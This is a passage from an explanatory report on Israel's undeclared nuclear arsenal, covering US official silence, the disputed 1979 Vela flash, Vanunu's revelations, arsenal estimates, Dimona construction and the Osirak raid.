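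McDonald, the letter's most direct critic, called it "reckless", mainly because he thought an honest answer would end American aid. That objection depends on his reading of the Symington and Glenn amendments. A more serious objection is that acknowledgement might push Arab governments to respond to an arsenal they have so far been able to ignore. The State Department worried about this in 1975, but the lawmakers did not address it in their letter.

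The State Department replied to the lawmakers on 1 June, two weeks late. Paul Guaglianone of its legislative affairs bureau wrote that under administrations of both parties the department did not comment publicly on "specific platforms and postures". He referred them to the Israeli government for questions about its capabilities. Rep. Joaquin Castro called this "bizarre" in his office's *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*. Israel's policy is neither to confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons, so the referral produced no answer.

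Two days later Castro questioned Rubio at a hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Rubio said of Israel that "most of the world assesses that they do" have nuclear weapons. He added that Israel had never acknowledged this and that the United States did not discuss it either, "as a feature of our foreign policy". Castro said he was shocked that the government would not try to learn an ally's red lines and tell Congress. Rubio called the request fair and suggested that lawmakers could get a fuller answer in a classified setting.

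Rubio was unusually frank about the policy, but he kept to it. He attributed the assessment to the rest of the world and so avoided giving one on behalf of the United States. His offer of a classified answer could still matter, because it would let Congress learn about the war's nuclear risks while the public silence continued. Castro had told the Washington Post that he could accept secrecy on some details, but not on whether Israel has nuclear weapons.

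In November The National reported that official American policy had not changed. The Republicans had just suffered heavy losses in the midterm elections, and Vice President JD Vance blamed them partly on the Iran war and America's relationship with Israel, but did not mention Israel's nuclear weapons.

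## What caused the 1979 Vela flash, and why was it never officially settled?

Under the 1969 understanding, Israel was not to test a nuclear weapon. Shortly before 01:00 GMT on 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 detected a double flash over the South Atlantic or southern Indian Ocean. Atmospheric nuclear explosions produce such flashes, and the United States had launched the satellite to look for them. The CIA put the probability of a test above 90 per cent, according to Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*. Suspicion fell on Israel, South Africa or both.

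In 1980 a White House panel of eight scientists, chaired by MIT electrical engineer Jack Ruina, decided that the flash was probably not nuclear. The satellite's two light sensors had recorded part of it differently. The panel thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight, as Wright and De Geer recount in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017). The US government has never published an agreed conclusion.

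### Why a nuclear explosion flashes twice

A nuclear explosion turns the bomb into plasma at about ten million degrees within a microsecond. X-rays from the plasma heat the surrounding air into a glowing fireball, which brightens as it grows. But the fireball also cools, and the shock wave at its edge becomes opaque and hides the hotter gas inside, so the light fades within thousandths of a second. As the shock wave cools further, it turns transparent again, and light from the interior escapes in a second pulse. Wright and De Geer write that this pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99 per cent of the energy. They argue that natural processes might match the brightness or the timing of the flash, but not both.

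Larger explosions take longer to fade and brighten again, so the timing indicates the size. The September flash was dimmest after 5 milliseconds and reached its second peak after 53, which suggests a yield of one to two kilotons, roughly a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's.

The flash's first pulse rose more slowly than in a French test used for comparison. American scientists suggested this was because a large mass surrounded the device, which would fit an explosion on a barge. But when researchers modelled a one-kiloton explosion surrounded by 100 tons of seawater, the first pulse disappeared, and nobody has published a model of a steel barge.

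### Why the sensors disagreed

The satellite's two sensors sat about 30 centimetres apart, and one was more sensitive than the other. Light from a distant source would reach both in practically the same way, so their readings should always have the same relationship. During the first pulse, the readings matched the pattern from 12 earlier nuclear explosions. During the second, the more sensitive sensor's reading was too high. This suggested an object close to the satellite and more visible from one sensor than the other, and it was the panel's main reason for doubting that the flash was a nuclear test.

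Wright, an Australian physicist, and De Geer, a retired Swedish defence scientist, suspect stray sunlight instead. The satellite's electronics normally filtered out sunlight reflected from the Earth, but stopped doing so once a flash triggered the sensors. Stray light then distorted the end of every recording, usually from about 100 milliseconds onwards. The panel cut off its comparison recordings at that point. But in tests after September 1979, stray light on Vela 6911 sometimes appeared within 10 or 20 milliseconds, and once within two. If it appeared that early on 22 September, it could have raised the second pulse on the more sensitive sensor.

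Nobody can check Vela 6911's recording of the flash against one of a recent explosion, because a memory fault had erased the second half of the satellite's recordings of nuclear tests from July 1972 to March 1978, and the only confirmed test it detected between then and September 1979 was too weak to trigger both sensors. The panel's report did not mention the fault. The satellite was also more than two years past its design life, which makes a malfunction in the second pulse more plausible but also gives reason to doubt the whole recording. Two other working Vela satellites and two early-warning satellites recorded nothing, though they may have been pointed elsewhere or blocked by cloud.

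### Had the satellites given false alarms before?

The Vela satellites had recorded about 100 signals that nobody could explain, among hundreds of thousands caused by lightning, cosmic rays and other ordinary events. Scientists called the unexplained signals the "zoo", and the panel thought the September flash was probably one of them.

Government contractors tried to reproduce the flash with a single fragment drifting past the sensors. The fragment had to be about a millimetre across, move at one metre per second, spin about two axes and carry a tiny mirror-like facet. They called this combination "conceivable, but so improbable as to stress reason". The panel suggested a cloud of debris instead, but did not model it. Wright and De Geer object that solar panels covered most of the satellite, and that debris from an impact on one would mostly fly straight out from its surface, away from the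 sensors' view.

Wright and De Geer also make a statistical argument, which contains a mistake. Of 83 zoo signals, about 39 were in the right brightness range and three lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. If brightness and duration are unrelated, the chance that a zoo signal has both properties is 0.017. They equate this with one signal in 5,000, or one in almost 1,400 years of sensor operation. But 0.017 is one in 59, or about one in 16 years of operation, which is not especially rare.

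A better argument is that no zoo signal in the available reports had two pulses on both sensors with the right timing and brightness for a nuclear explosion. But Richard Muller, a physicist on the panel, told a 2019 conference of former officials and scientists that double-humped pulses turned out to be common. De Geer replied that the records showed no true double pulse from a non-nuclear source. Only a few of the recordings are public, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

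### Sound in the ocean

Wright and De Geer examined the other evidence in a companion article, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018). The strongest evidence came from underwater microphones. Sound travels slowest in a layer of the ocean roughly a kilometre down, and waves that stray from this layer bend back towards it. They lose little energy, so microphones can detect even a modest explosion from thousands of kilometres away.

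Three microphones near Ascension Island, in the mid-Atlantic, picked up a signal 110 minutes after the flash. The US Naval Research Laboratory had about 75 people study it and sent the White House a report of some 300 pages on 30 June 1980. The laboratory estimated from the way the signal had spread out that it had travelled about 10,000 kilometres. At 1.5 kilometres per second, it would have left its source within a minute of the flash. The close match is partly luck, since a 5 per cent error in the distance would move the time by more than five minutes.

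The laboratory placed the source near the Prince Edward Islands, a South African possession between Africa and Antarctica. The islands lie south-east of Ascension, but the sound arrived from the south-southwest. De Geer and Wright attribute this to an echo off an undersea ridge near the South Sandwich Islands. This is plausible and fits the distance, but an echo makes the location less certain than a direct signal would.

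Alan Berman, the laboratory's director, was convinced because the signal resembled those from French tests in the Pacific. But De Geer and Wright identify two French tests as the likely comparison, and each had a yield above 900 kilotons, several hundred times the estimate for the September flash. The panel dismissed the sound as only a few decibels above the background noise, while Berman reported a signal-to-noise ratio of more than 300, which is about 25 decibels if the ratio refers to power. The laboratory's report would show who was right, but it is still classified.

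### The upper atmosphere

The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico recorded an unusual wave in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere. According to TheCollector's *The Vela Incident*, the wave moved from south-east to north-west, roughly as a disturbance from the suspected site would. But the observation is weak evidence on its own, because the site is more than 12,000 kilometres from Arecibo, and storms and solar activity also cause such waves.

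### Missing debris and radioactive sheep

American aircraft searched for radioactive debris and found none. Scientists in New Zealand reported fallout in rainwater, but this proved to be a false alarm. The search was poor, and John Deutch, then a senior Energy Department official, called the Air Force's delay of several days in sending aircraft "chillingly bad". Rain near the site could also have removed much of the debris from a small explosion at sea level. Even so, the failure to find debris counts against a test, since searchers would have had some chance of detecting one.

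Possible fallout turned up in Australian sheep. Lester Van Middlesworth of the University of Tennessee regularly tested thyroids from a Melbourne slaughterhouse for iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission that builds up in the thyroids of grazing animals. Half of it decays every eight days. He measured a faint signal at the energy expected from iodine-131 in sheep slaughtered on 22 October 1979, and weaker hints in two samples from November.

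Van Middlesworth at first thought he had found nothing. His readings after French tests had been 100 to 1,000 picocuries per gram, while estimates for the October sample range from about 0.7 to 1.9. He changed his mind in February 1980, when he remeasured the same glands and the signal was gone, as expected if iodine-131 had decayed.

Experts then argued about how far the signal stood above the background. Van Middlesworth claimed six standard deviations, the Naval Research Laboratory five, and Harold Beck of the Energy Department one. In February 1981 they agreed on 3.1, and De Geer and Wright calculate 3.2. Random noise would produce a signal that strong about once in 1,000 measurements. Beck worried that decaying radon had produced the signal attributed to iodine. The later measurements rule out long-lived contamination in the glands, but they do not fully rule out radon, because its level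 in a laboratory varies from day to day.

The weather was consistent with a nuclear test. American scientists calculated that a cloud starting near Marion Island, one of the Prince Edward Islands, would have passed over south-eastern Australia on 26 September, when about five millimetres of rain fell on the grazing land that supplied Melbourne. De Geer and Wright also considered civilian sources of iodine-131 and found none realistic.

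### How much do weak signals add up to?

None of this supporting evidence would prove a test by itself. To combine it, we can estimate how many times more likely each observation would be if there had been a test than if there had not. Multiplying these ratios together shows how far the evidence should shift the odds. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Evidence | Effect on the odds if independent | Effect if partly dependent |
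|---|---|---|
| Starting odds from the satellite recording | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Underwater sound | × 3 | × 3 |
| Iodine-131 in sheep | × 3 | × 2 |
| Ionospheric wave | × 1.5 | × 1.2 |
| No airborne debris | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| **Final odds of a test** | **6.75 to 1 (87 per cent)** | **3.6 to 1 (78 per cent)** |

Simple multiplication works only if the observations are independent apart from their connection to a possible test, and these are not entirely independent. Investigators already knew the date of the flash when they searched for anything odd, and people who check enough instruments will usually find something. The weather calculation also started from the location indicated by the sound analysis, so an error in that analysis would weaken the match with the sheep evidence.

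A listening station at Argentia in Newfoundland also picked up the sound. This second detection helps show that the sound was real, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because an undersea earthquake loud enough to reach Ascension might also reach Newfoundland. Multiplying the odds by three again would therefore be wrong.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at four to one against a test would end at about 1.7 to 1 in favour if the pieces of evidence were independent of each other, and slightly below even odds if they were partly dependent. The argument over the two sensors therefore still matters, despite the later evidence. On the public evidence a test seems more likely than not, but the CIA's 90 per cent estimate is hard to justify without the classified reports.

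### The panel and the intelligence agencies

The first scientists to examine the signal thought it was nuclear. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reports that in October 1979 a group advising the CIA found it consistent with an explosion in the atmosphere. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist in the group, said he would bet two to one on a test, but he later joined Ruina's panel and changed his mind. He has since recalled that nobody in the CIA's group really specialised in such signals.

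*US Interagency Intelligence Memorandum, "The 22 September 1979 Event"* (December 1979) was written on the assumption that the flash was a nuclear explosion, as the National Security Council had requested, according to the Wilson Center's fuller summary. Another archive summary describes this assumption as the study's conclusion, so the study is weaker evidence than it looks.

One member of the panel told a journalist that its members began by thinking the odds were four to one for a test and ended at four to one against. In 2019 Muller put the chance of a nuclear event even lower, "as close to zero as it gets", and said the panel had used milder language out of "scientific politeness".

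The conclusion angered many in the intelligence agencies. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". Scientists at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories and the Naval Research Laboratory also rejected it. Government experts were themselves divided, though. Jerry Mullins, an analyst at Livermore, considered a test "not proven", and Deutch still believed in 2019 that there had been none.

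President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary on the day of the flash that it was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". On 27 February 1980 he recorded a "growing belief among our scientists that the Israelis did indeed conduct a nuclear test". The panel had tentatively reached the opposite conclusion the month before. Cohen and Burr think Carter may have relied on early findings from the Naval Research Laboratory.

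### Who could have done it?

If the flash was a nuclear test, Israel was probably involved. It certainly had enough material for one. South Africa was also an obvious suspect, because satellites had found a test site in its Kalahari desert in 1977. But John Despres, the CIA's intelligence officer for non-proliferation at the time, believes South Africa did not have enough enriched uranium for the only device it had designed. The South African historian Anna-Mart van Wyk thinks it had enough uranium but agrees that it had no complete device.

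South African help would have been useful to Israel because the suspected site was remote and lay near South African islands. The two countries had secret military dealings, and South Africa had supplied Israel with a small amount of natural uranium in the 1960s. Van Wyk says South African sources have described a joint naval operation near the Prince Edward Islands that included a nuclear test, but nobody has corroborated their accounts.

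Most of the other evidence against Israel is hearsay. In February 1980 Dan Raviv of CBS News reported that Israel had carried out the test. He relied on an unpublished Israeli book, which the censor later banned, and on Eliyahu Speiser, a Labor Party politician. Raviv filed the story from Rome to avoid the censor, and Israel withdrew his press credentials. Anselm Yaron, a former head of Israel's Jericho missile programme, was working with Ruina at MIT that year. When Ruina explained in a talk why a test was unlikely, Yaron reportedly told him, "don't be too sure". American officials circulated such information but judged it not credible enough to pursue.

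American eavesdroppers found no communications about a test, which does not surprise Avner Cohen, since very few Israelis would have known about it. The NZ Herald reported in 2018 that Israel had dismissed the claim that it was responsible. South Africa has never acknowledged any nuclear weapons cooperation with Israel. American analysts also considered whether India, Pakistan or the Soviet Union was responsible, or whether the explosion was accidental, but little public evidence supports any of these explanations.

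Israel had a possible reason to test. Simple bombs may work without a test, but Mullins thought data from such a small explosion could help designers understand a weapon's performance "at a fairly sophisticated level". A test would have broken Israel's commitment to Nixon, but as long as nobody could prove Israel had tested, both governments could carry on as if it had kept its word.

### What a finding of "test" would have cost Carter

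Six months before the flash, Egypt and Israel had signed a peace treaty that Carter had negotiated, and Burr and Cohen argue that a finding against Israel could have wrecked it. Israel had also joined the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, and the Glenn amendment as it then stood called for cutting aid to a country like Israel if it tested. Carter would have had to punish Israel or explain why he would not, and either would have meant discussing an arsenal that Washington had refused to mention for a decade. A finding against South Africa would have complicated his efforts to get it to sign the NPT.

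Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, set up the panel in late October 1979, around the time the story leaked. He limited it to technical questions, chiefly whether the signal might have a natural cause or be a false alarm. The panel was therefore not supposed to consider which countries had the motive and means to test, although this affects how likely a test was in the first place. Mullins recalled Ruina telling him in 1985 that his job was "to see if there was any other explanation".

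Whether the flash could have had a natural cause is an easier question than whether a test or a meteoroid was more likely, because scientists can almost always think of some natural explanation for a single odd recording. The panel also judged that the flash was probably not nuclear, but it never gave a probability for the meteoroid. Muller objected that Ruina's remark did not represent the other members, and he found the idea of political pressure on them laughable.

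He may well be right that nobody pressured the panel. Despres thought pressure was unnecessary, because punishing a country would have required much stronger proof than the intelligence could provide, and the uncertainty suited the administration. One possible public position listed in a January 1980 National Security Council paper was to stress that nobody could tell whether the flash was nuclear. There was pressure outside the panel, however. Leonard Weiss, an aide to Senator John Glenn, says a senior State Department official warned him that he would destroy his reputation if he kept calling the flash a nuclear test.

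The panel also finished its main report in May 1980, a month before the Naval Research Laboratory delivered its own. Garwin said in 2019 that he "would have loved" to have had the laboratory's data. Berman's team briefed the panel in December 1980, and Muller remembers a long supplementary report that covered the acoustic and sheep evidence. Cohen and Burr have asked the government to release both documents. They wrote after the conference that the Navy appeared to have found the laboratory's report and begun reviewing it, but that they could not locate the panel's supplement.

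## What did Mordechai Vanunu reveal, and how large is the arsenal?

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave the first detailed account of weapons work inside Dimona. He had moved to Israel from Morocco as a child and worked at Dimona from the late 1970s until 1985, mostly in the underground reprocessing plant that American inspectors had failed to find. He also studied at the university in Beersheba, where he took up left-wing and pro-Palestinian politics. Before losing his job in a round of layoffs, he smuggled in a camera and took nearly 60 photographs. They showed the plant's control room, the sealed glove boxes in which workers handled plutonium, and what appeared to be models of weapon parts.

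Vanunu took the film to Australia. In 1986 he told his story to a freelance journalist in Sydney, who offered it to the Sunday Times in London.

### How the Sunday Times checked his account

The newspaper had reason to be careful, because three years earlier it had published forged diaries of Adolf Hitler. Its reporter Peter Hounam interviewed Vanunu in Sydney and brought him to London that September. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Aldermaston, Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, then questioned him over two days. Barnaby asked the same questions in different ways and found no inconsistencies. Theodore Taylor, who had designed bombs for the United States, studied Vanunu's photographs and testimony and concluded that Israel had been a fully fledged nuclear weapons state for at least a decade.

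The Sunday Times also put some of the material to the Israeli embassy, which dismissed it. While the paper was still checking the story, the Sunday Mirror obtained it through the freelance journalist. On 28 September the Mirror printed Vanunu's picture and suggested he was a fraud.

The Sunday Times published Vanunu's account on 5 October. It described the reprocessing plant floor by floor and reported that the plant produced about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year. It also reported that Dimona made materials for weapons more powerful than a simple fission bomb. Horovitz recalls in *Israel has some 90 nuclear bombs* that the newspaper used Vanunu's information to estimate that Israel had produced more than 100 warheads. Most outsiders had thought the number was around two dozen.

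### Abduction and trial

Vanunu had disappeared by then. An agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had befriended him in London under the name Cindy and persuaded him to fly to Rome with her on 30 September. Other agents overpowered and drugged him there, then took him to Israel by sea. The Israeli government admitted in November that it was holding him, but did not say how he had got to Israel. In December he wrote on his palm that he had been hijacked in Rome, then held his palm against the window of a police van for photographers.

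A Jerusalem court tried Vanunu behind closed doors. In March 1988 it convicted him of treason and espionage and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, counted from his abduction. He spent more than 11 of those years in solitary confinement.

Israel released Vanunu in April 2004 but barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission. He went back to prison for nearly three months in 2010 for breaking these rules. Arab News' *How long can Israel’s policy of deliberate nuclear ambiguity hold?* describes the restrictions as still strictly enforced.

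### Why the disclosure did not end opacity

Vanunu's evidence was much stronger than a politician's slip of the tongue. Israel all but confirmed it by prosecuting him, since a state has little reason to jail someone for making false claims about its secrets. The historian Ahron Bregman told Arab News that Israel's treatment of Vanunu "just proves that it has probably got it".

But this was still an inference, because Israel could punish him for disclosing secrets without saying publicly which of his claims were true, and the closed trial meant the court didn't have to say so either. The American government had reached a conclusion about the arsenal more than a decade earlier, so Vanunu told it little that would have required a change of policy. Arab governments could have demanded a response, but they would have had to explain what they intended to do about a large arsenal. The disclosure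 may have helped Israel by making its deterrent more credible without an official statement. Some people suspected that Israel had let him talk for this reason, though its effort to capture and silence him makes that hard to believe.

The disclosure caused more trouble for Israel's suppliers. Francis Perrin's interview about French help appeared in the same newspaper a week later, and the campaign over Norway's heavy water began the following month.

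Vanunu's punishment also discouraged others from speaking. Kristensen and Korda (2022) write that people with knowledge of the programme have been understandably reluctant to do so since. No other insider has published comparable evidence, so analysts still depend heavily on what Vanunu saw as a technician before the end of 1985.

### Could Dimona make 40 kilograms a year?

Vanunu said the plant produced about nine plutonium "buttons" a week, each weighing around 130 grams. That comes to 40 kilograms over a working year of some 34 weeks, which would be enough for ten weapons at four kilograms each.

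The Dimona reactor should not have been able to make so much plutonium. Israel and France had described it as a reactor of about 24 megawatts. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, a reactor of that power would make only about 6.5 kilograms in a year of 300 running days.

To make 40 kilograms in 300 days, the reactor would need to run at 40,000 ÷ (300 × 0.9), or about 148 megawatts. The Sunday Times accepted this figure and reported that Israel had raised the reactor's power to around 150 megawatts.

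Most later analysts think Israel did raise the power, but by much less. Six times as much heat would require six times as much cooling, but satellite images taken decades apart show no new cooling towers at Dimona. Many estimates therefore put the upper limit at around 70 megawatts, which would yield 19 kilograms of plutonium a year.

About half of Vanunu's figure still needs explaining. He saw plutonium leaving the reprocessing plant, and that amount need not match what the reactor made that year. If spent fuel had piled up, the plant could have separated plutonium faster than the reactor produced it until it cleared the backlog. Some of the metal may also have come from older weapons that Israel was refurbishing. Or he may have taken the rate in productive weeks as the average. Nobody outside Israel can tell which explanation is right, but he need not have lied for any of them to be true.

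| Average power | Plutonium a year | Total over 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 megawatts | 6.5 kg | about 390 kg |
| 55 megawatts | 15 kg | about 890 kg |
| 70 megawatts | 19 kg | about 1,130 kg |
| 150 megawatts | 40 kg | about 2,430 kg |

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* page estimates that Israel had 900 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 100, at the start of 2024. A reactor averaging 55 megawatts since 1964 would have made that much. This does not confirm that Dimona ran at that lower power, because analysts calculate the stockpile from assumptions about how the reactor ran. SIPRI estimated 740 to 1,090 kilograms for the start of 2022 and noted that little is public about Dimona's power or operating history.

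The lower power also suggests that Israel had fewer weapons than the Sunday Times reported. At 15 kilograms a year from 1966, when reprocessing began, Israel would have had about 300 kilograms of plutonium by 1986. If it had used all of it, at four or five kilograms per weapon, it could have made 60 to 75 weapons.

### From plutonium to warheads

The most widely cited current estimate is about 90 warheads, from Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists. They published it in a new edition of the *Nuclear Notebook* on 10 November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*. The organisation's previous edition gave the same figure.

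The fissile materials panel estimates that Israel had accumulated 800 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium by early 2025, in theory enough for 160 to 250 weapons. The low figure assumes 800 kilograms at five kilograms per weapon, and the high figure 1,000 kilograms at four. Horovitz reports that Israel could build "another" 160 to 250 bombs with this plutonium, but that range includes the weapons it already has. Ninety warheads would contain 360 to 450 kilograms, leaving 350 to 640 kilograms, enough for roughly 70 to 160 more.

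Kristensen and Knight-Boyle think that Israel, like other nuclear states, keeps some of this plutonium as a strategic reserve. It also has a limited number of nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles, and its military plans call for a limited number of warheads. For these reasons, they suspect claims of several hundred warheads are exaggerated, ynet reports.

Estimates of the size of Israel's arsenal vary widely. *Construction Detected at Israeli Nuclear Weapons Site* (Shetty, 2025) cites a range of 70 to 400 weapons that the Federation of American Scientists reported in 2007, with the lower end thought more likely. In a 2015 email that hackers later released, former Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote that Israel had 200 weapons. The Washington Times (2016) contrasted his figure with the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1999 estimate of 60 to 80. Kristensen sided with the agency. Powell had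 held posts that gave him access to secret intelligence, but he may have been repeating a published figure.

SIPRI also uses the figure of 90. *Israeli nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2022) places it at the lower end of a range that other analysts extend to 300. SIPRI's figure is not independent confirmation, because Kristensen co-writes both surveys and, according to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, its country tables summarise the *Notebook*'s findings. The steady total also does not show that the arsenal has stopped growing. Israel could have added a dozen warheads since 2021 without outsiders seeing anything that would lead them to revise the number.

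The International Panel on Fissile Materials says Israel may also have about 300 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that it diverted from the NUMEC plant in Pennsylvania. At 25 kilograms per weapon, a common rule of thumb, this would be enough for 12 more weapons. But no one has proved the diversion, and Israel may have used some of the uranium to make other weapon materials.

### What kind of weapons?

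Vanunu's testimony suggested that Israel had moved beyond simple fission bombs. A passage quoted by Informed Comment (2015) lists miniaturised warheads, boosted fission weapons and thermonuclear weapons.

In a boosted weapon, a small amount of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, fuses inside the plutonium core as it explodes. The fusion releases neutrons that split more of the plutonium, which produces a larger explosion from the same material or allows a smaller warhead to produce the same explosion. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, has a separate second stage, which radiation from the first explosion compresses and ignites. Its yield can be many times greater.

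Horovitz reports that Kristensen and Knight-Boyle think Israel's weapons are probably single-stage and boosted, though they consider hydrogen bombs possible. That seems the safer reading of Vanunu's evidence. Boosted weapons and hydrogen bombs use some of the same materials, so finding those materials at Dimona does not show which kind Israel built. Israel has also tested at most once, and at low yield, so it would have trouble knowing whether a second stage worked.

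### Aircraft, missiles and submarines

Analysts also estimate the number of warheads from the delivery systems. In 2024 SIPRI assigned about 30 to aircraft and up to 50 to Jericho ballistic missiles, according to Ynetnews' *Israel has 90 nuclear warheads*. Subtracting these from the total of 90 leaves about ten for submarines.

| System | Approximate warheads | Reported capability | Main uncertainty |
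|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 aircraft, possibly F-15s | 30 | Gravity bombs | Which squadrons have a nuclear role |
| Jericho 2 and 3 missiles | Up to 50 | Ranges of over 1,500 km and about 4,000 km | How many missiles there are |
| Dolphin-class submarines | 10 | Cruise missiles fired from torpedo tubes | Whether a nuclear version exists, and its range |

For years the F-16 was the aircraft most likely to carry Israel's nuclear weapons, though Kristensen and Knight-Boyle think only one or two squadrons have nuclear duties. There is less evidence that the F-15 has a nuclear role. According to ynet, when Israel sent F-15s from Tel Nof air base to an exercise in Britain in September 2019, an American official remarked that it had sent its nuclear squadron. Israel is also replacing older F-16s with F-35s. The United States and several of its allies give the F-35 a nuclear role, but according to The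 National, an American official would not say whether Israel had asked for the upgrade needed for that role.

Israel keeps its Jericho missiles at Sdot Micha, in the centre of the country. Satellite images show 23 caves or bunkers there, in clusters of 14 and nine. Each appears to have two entrances and might hold two mobile launchers, so the site could have room for 46 launchers. This fits the estimate of 25 to 50, though some bunkers may not be full. Israel first tested the Jericho 3 in 2008 and probably deployed it about three years later. It can reach all of Iran and Pakistan, as well as Moscow. Israel National News mentions reports of an upgraded version with a range above 5,500 kilometres.

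The submarine force is the least certain part of the arsenal. Each German-built Dolphin submarine reportedly has four wider, 650-millimetre torpedo tubes besides its six standard ones. Analysts speculate that Israel uses the wider tubes to launch a nuclear-armed naval version of the Popeye Turbo, an air-launched missile. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle think rumours of a range above 1,000 kilometres are probably exaggerated. If the range is shorter, a submarine would have to leave the Mediterranean and sail much closer to Iran to hit Tehran.

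Israel probably keeps its nuclear warheads separate from their delivery systems in peacetime. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle believe Israel stores the aircraft bombs disassembled, in underground sites away from the air bases. Israel would therefore need some time to make them ready.

### What is Israel building at Dimona?

Israel began a large excavation near the reactor around 2018 or 2019. The International Panel on Fissile Materials drew attention to it in February 2021, and satellite images have since shown that it is several storeys deep and has access tunnels. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle call it the largest construction project at the site in decades.

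In September 2025 the Associated Press showed newer images to seven experts. All of them linked the work to the weapons programme, and three thought it was probably a new heavy-water reactor, Shetty reports. One of the three, Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, called his judgement "circumstantial" but found it "very hard to imagine it is anything else". The other four said it could be a reactor or a plant for assembling warheads. No containment dome was visible, though Israel could add one later or choose a design without one.

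Kristensen and Knight-Boyle more cautiously think the work is probably part of a plan to extend the life of the existing reactor, which Israeli officials want to run until 2040. Images from 2026 also show a new circular structure about as wide as that reactor. They see no sign that the structure is a reactor and say it could be something ordinary, such as a storage tank.

The condition of the old reactor gives some support to Lewis's view. Its aluminium vessel is reportedly deteriorating, and a life-extension project cannot replace the vessel, so Israel will eventually need a new reactor if it wants to keep producing weapon materials.

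Israel may want to replace the Dimona reactor even though it has plenty of plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, but the tritium used in boosted weapons has a half-life of only about 12 years. A country that stopped making tritium would lose half its supply every 12 years or so, and would eventually have to buy more or give up boosting. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks Dimona may now run mainly to make tritium. A replacement reactor could also make more plutonium, but building one would not by itself mean that Israel planned a larger arsenal.

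## What have attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran achieved?

Israel has attacked three countries to keep them from getting nuclear weapons, though it will not acknowledge its own. Its aircraft destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. It bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026, and the United States took part both times. The strikes were preventive, meant to destroy a capability before it could become a threat. All three countries belonged to the NPT and, unlike Israel, had promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

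### The raid on Osirak

According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Iraq signed the NPT in 1969 and began to consider a bomb as early as 1971, out of fear of an Israeli arsenal. It asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor called Osirak instead. That September, Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

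Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium. It used ordinary water and highly enriched fuel, which contains little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. Iraq would have had to place extra uranium in or around the core. A bomb needs four or five kilograms of plutonium. The Iraqis thought that adding uranium would let them make about two kilograms a year, while the French estimated four and the Israelis eight. The CIA estimated one kilogram, or perhaps ten if Iraq surrounded the core with a blanket of uranium, which the agency thought Iraq could hardly do unnoticed.

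The controls at Osirak were much stronger than those at Dimona, where American scientists had spent about a day a year as guests. French technicians worked at Osirak continuously and filed daily reports, and IAEA inspectors were to come every two to four weeks. Reiter writes that diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of heavy, radioactive rods in and out of the pool. It would also have used extra fuel, which France could have stopped supplying.

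These controls had weaknesses. Iraq kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after Iranian aircraft bombed the site, and its agreement to admit French technicians ran only until 1989. France had also delivered about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which is bomb-grade, though this was too little for a simple weapon. Israel also knew from experience that a country could use a French research reactor to build a bomb while assuring others that the reactor was peaceful.

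On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes, killing a French technician. The reactor had not yet started up, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that bombing it later could have spread radioactivity over Baghdad. His government announced that it would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against Israel, and he told an interviewer that future prime ministers would do the same in similar circumstances. This policy became known as the Begin doctrine.

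On 19 June the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted 15–0 for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the raid. The Council noted that Iraq was an NPT member whose safeguards the IAEA considered satisfactory, and that Israel was not a member. It said Iraq was entitled to compensation and called on Israel "urgently to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards". In 1987 the IAEA's general conference observed that the Council had made this demand of no other country.

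The resolution contained no penalties, and Israel ignored it. The United States held up some F-16 deliveries for about two months. When the IAEA's general conference rejected Israel's credentials in 1982, the American delegation walked out, and Washington withheld money until the agency confirmed that Israel could take part fully. Iran revived this grievance in June 2026, when its mission in Vienna accused Washington of having used the agency's budget to protect Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*.

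### Did the raid stop Iraq's bomb?

Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States and its allies in 1991, and many people credit Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the war, thanked the pilots for making his job easier.

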